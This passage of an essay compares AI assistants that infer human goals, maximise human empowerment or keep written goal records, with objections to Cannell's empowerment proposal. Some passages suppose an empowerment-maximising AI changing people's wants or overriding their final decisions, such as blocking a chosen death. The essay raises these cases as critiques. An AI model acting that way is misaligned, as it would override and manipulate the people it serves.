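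The person's beliefs are also unknown. Wilson and colleagues model agents that act rationally on their beliefs and preferences, and note that such an agent can behave oddly because of mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty understanding of how the world works. For example, the person on the stairs may think the lift is broken.

One reason Heitzig and Potham give for their approach is that an assistant with no belief about a person's present goal can't be wrong about it. People's goals change, and researchers have argued that observation can't identify them. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic assistant can be useful as well as safe.

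Empowerment escapes the problem, but goal-attainment power escapes only part of it, because calculating it requires a model of how a person with each goal would act, and that model is the planner. For example, the motorised chair has one button for the kitchen and one for the bathroom, and records show that people press each button half the time. The records fit a sensible model, in which people press the button for the room they want, and also a perverse model, in which they always press the opposite one. Under the sensible model, people in a correctly wired chair have 1 bit of goal-attainment power (leaving aside the goal of staying put), so the assistant leaves the chair alone. Under the perverse model, they never reach the room they want, so the assistant swaps the wires and ruins a working chair.

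Nobody would deliberately build the perverse model, because common sense about people rules it out. The data don't rule it out, and common sense helps much less with finer questions, such as how often someone slips. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore warn that their results apply to real people only as far as the behaviour model is accurate.

An assistant that maximises empowerment scores the chair at 1 bit under either model, so it would never swap the wires by mistake. It also wouldn't repair a chair whose wires really were crossed, because the score would stay the same.

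### Goals that come in through behaviour

ESR and Empower learn from people's actions, which depend on their goals. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues describe their learned representations as encoding the states a person may want to reach, given the person's current action.

In a simple case, the prediction is the same number that goal inference would produce. Suppose a person wants the kitchen on half their trips and the bathroom on the other half, and always gets there in the end. They start by stepping left on 90% of kitchen trips and 10% of bathroom trips. After a step left, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

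(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

that they want the kitchen. ESR never considers what they want. It learns that 90% of trips beginning with a step left end in the kitchen, so it gives the kitchen a probability of 0.9.

The two assistants then use the number differently. One clears the way to the kitchen. The other, ESR, is rewarded more when the partner's steps better predict where the partner ends up, so its reward doesn't particularly favour the kitchen. ESR also needs no assumption about rationality, because the accuracy of a prediction about where people go doesn't depend on what they wanted. It has no belief about goals in the sense that matters to Armstrong and Mindermann, but its predictions still contain some information about those goals.

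A language model that predicts a programmer's next line is closer to goal inference. The probability of a line is an average over the purposes the programmer might have:

P(line | code) = Σ P(purpose | code) × P(line | purpose, code).

Suppose a program has just read in some numbers, and 60% of programmers would sort them next. At the threshold that Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, the assistant stops and leaves the choice to the programmer. If the programmer has already written a comment explaining that the program finds the median, the probability of sorting might rise to 95%. The assistant would then write the line at the same threshold, because the comment is evidence of the programmer's purpose.

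The assistant can still be wrong about a person. The one programmer in twenty who had a cleverer way to find the median gets a suggestion meant for the other nineteen. This doesn't much concern Ellis and colleagues, who want the assistant to do what is obvious and useful to the most people. They also class empowerment methods as a special case of the assistance game, in which empowerment stands in for the reward that only the person knows. On that view, an empowerment assistant still acts on an estimate of what people want. The estimate is crude, but misreading a few of a person's actions is much less likely to make it badly wrong for them.

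### The case for empowering humanity

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the most ambitious argument for leaving people's values out. It argues that AI systems far more capable than any household robot don't need a detailed model of human values to be safe and can simply empower people.

The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things along the way, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence. Cannell expects capable AI systems to have some drive to seek such things, and to have models of themselves and of others. The difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one is then whose empowerment it calculates. Most technical obstacles to building an altruistic AI would also apply to a selfish one, so anyone who thinks a power-seeking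 AI is possible should think a power-giving one is possible too.

Cannell also argues that long-range forecasts of what a person will value are uncertain, because people's values drift and any error in a model of them grows as the AI looks further ahead. Such a forecast has to cover many possible values, and power is useful for nearly all of them. Cannell conjectures that as the discount factor approaches 1, the plan that maximises a person's power approaches the plan that maximises what they value.

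Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open, the best-known formal result on this subject, doesn't show that keeping options open always serves a person's goals. For someone saving for a house, the plan that gets them the house and the plan that makes them as rich as possible may be identical for twenty-nine years. In the thirtieth year they want to spend the money, but an assistant that maximises their future options would favour keeping it.

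Several commenters objected along these lines. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI which is only meant to make someone powerful would oppose their using that power, because using it may deplete it, and would do better by turning them into a person who wants power for its own sake. Cannell replied that the AI would have to preserve people's identity, since otherwise it wouldn't be empowering *them*. The response was that identity would be a constraint on the search, and the AI would still change whatever the constraint allowed. Another commenter asked how the formula distinguishes an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone from one that spends Monday making them want power more. Cannell thought that a superhuman AI would find it more effective to earn the money itself. That may often be true, but it is a prediction about which method works better, and it gives the AI no reason to avoid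 the other method.

A third objection came from the lunar lander that hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test, and that landing would score highest if fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and a safe landing led to years of work on the ground. This is a good answer about hovering, but it doesn't help with decisions that are meant to be final. A commenter called JenniferRM raised the case of a person who decides to die after five hundred good years. Cannell held that a fully aligned AI would prevent this too, because the wish to die usually comes from suffering that the person would rather be rid of. Someone else pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia.

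The most direct objection to the measure is a thought experiment about a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment would be huge because their actions would have enormous effects, but they would have no idea how to get anything they wanted. They might also prefer less power, for instance so that a typing error couldn't destroy the sun. Cannell's essay partly answers this objection while discussing a related problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any reader control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so on a naive calculation the reader already has that money. Cannell suggests counting only what a person could realistically work out how to do, but then the AI needs a model of how people think and act.

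When challenged, Cannell also conceded that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people value. The AI would learn their short-term values directly, which Cannell expects to be much easier. The "almost" in the title refers to this exception. It may be small for an AI planning over centuries, but it covers almost all the work of an assistant that opens doors or completes code.

### Using goals when the evidence is good

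Cannell's division by time is one way to combine the approaches. Another is to start with equal weights on a list of goals and update them as the person acts. Suppose an assistant can hold open only one of two doors, and the left door leads to a study and the right door to three other rooms. If reaching each room is a goal with equal weight, the left door is worth ¼ and the right door ¾, so the assistant holds the right one.

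The partner now steps left. If people who want the study do this 90% of the time, and people who want another room do it 30% of the time, the weight on the study rises from 0.25 to 0.5. After a second step left it is 0.75, and the assistant changes doors. The assistant therefore chooses the door that suits the most goals until the partner's goal is clear, and then helps with that goal. However, it again depends on a behaviour model, which can misread the partner: someone who steps left to look at a painting will lose the door they needed.

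A simpler design keeps two separate assistants, one that infers goals and one that maximises empowerment, and switches between them according to confidence. Du and colleagues' block-moving grid suggests where to switch. If each failure counts as the full 1,000 steps, goal inference with two candidate goals frees a partner in the centre faster on average than empowerment only if the chance that one of them is the true goal is above 99.5%. But if a stuck partner could get the block moved by complaining, so that a failure counted as only 20 steps, the threshold would fall to about 73%. The confidence the assistant needs therefore depends mostly on how easily people can correct it.

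An assistant may be 99% sure that a person wants goal A rather than goal B when the person wants neither, so it must also judge whether the person's goal is among those it is considering. The robot in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* could detect when it was not, but a robot that detects this will often do nothing. It would be better to protect the person's options.

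A commenter on Cannell's essay suggested a different trigger, in which a higher-level module detects when a person intends to commit to a course of action and switches from empowering them to helping them carry it out. This would deal with the one-way door, where protecting options is the mistake. The commenter was doubtful about the idea, with some reason, since the module would have to recognise the person's intention just when a wrong guess is hardest to undo.

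### Writing the goals down

The opposing view is that assistants have too little information about people's goals and should record them. Molinaro and colleagues, writing about office work, propose a store of goals that persists from one task to the next and links each request to the larger purpose it serves. In one of their examples, a person asks for a summary of a report, and the right summary depends on whether they are preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project. Counting options is little help here, because an assistant that produced all three summaries would leave the person free to choose but give them more to read.

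The store would hold both the goals people state and those the system infers, and would mark the inferred ones as provisional until the person endorses them. Molinaro and colleagues want both sources because each has gaps. They cite 2008 work by Bond and colleagues, in which people asked to list their objectives often left out some they later recognised as important. A system can suggest missing goals, but many of a person's priorities leave no observable trace.

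This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since treating what people say as evidence of what they want is still an assumption about people. But that assumption is much easier to accept than Boltzmann rationality, and the person can check the result. A programmer can read "find the median" on a screen and cross it out, but can't see which purposes a language model has averaged over.

The explicit record of goals has drawbacks that empowerment avoids. Somebody has to keep it up to date, and a goal that was right last week can mislead the assistant today. An employer could read it. It may also influence the person. Molinaro and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which people were less likely to act on goals that an AI wrote for them than on goals they set themselves, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded. This suggests that a system shouldn't be too quick to fill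 in the record. The record also leaves out options that a person would want to keep for reasons they haven't thought of yet, and empowerment works best in that situation.

### An experiment to separate the positions

Programming would be a good place to test these claims, because researchers can give people different goals without changing anything the assistant sees at the start. Every participant would get the same opening code, which reads in a list of numbers. Half would privately receive a task that requires sorting the list. The other half would have to find the longest run of rising values, which requires keeping the original order.

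Each person would work with Empower, an assistant that infers the goal from their typing, an assistant that asks for a one-sentence goal and keeps that goal on the screen, an untrained model limited to equally short and infrequent suggestions, or no assistant. The researchers would prepare two versions of the opening code. Programmers would go on to write sorting code about 60% of the time after one version and about 90% after the other. The researchers would measure how long people took to finish a correct program.

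If Empower helps without relying on common intentions, both groups should gain about equally over working alone, with either version of the code. If it relies on them, it should help the people who need to sort but slow down the others, mainly in the 90% version, where the low threshold lets it write the sorting line unasked. The assistant with the written goal should help both groups, though they lose the time it takes to write the sentence. Changing some participants' tasks halfway through would show how much an outdated goal reduces that help, and whether the assistant that infers goals detects the change before the person edits the record.

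Assistants like ESR need a different test because players don't type their goals in Overcooked. Researchers could train a small classifier to predict the partner's goal from the assistant's internal representations, erase the information the classifier uses, and measure how much worse the assistant becomes. For comparison, they would also have to erase a similar amount of unrelated information from a second copy, because almost any damage to a network makes it less helpful.
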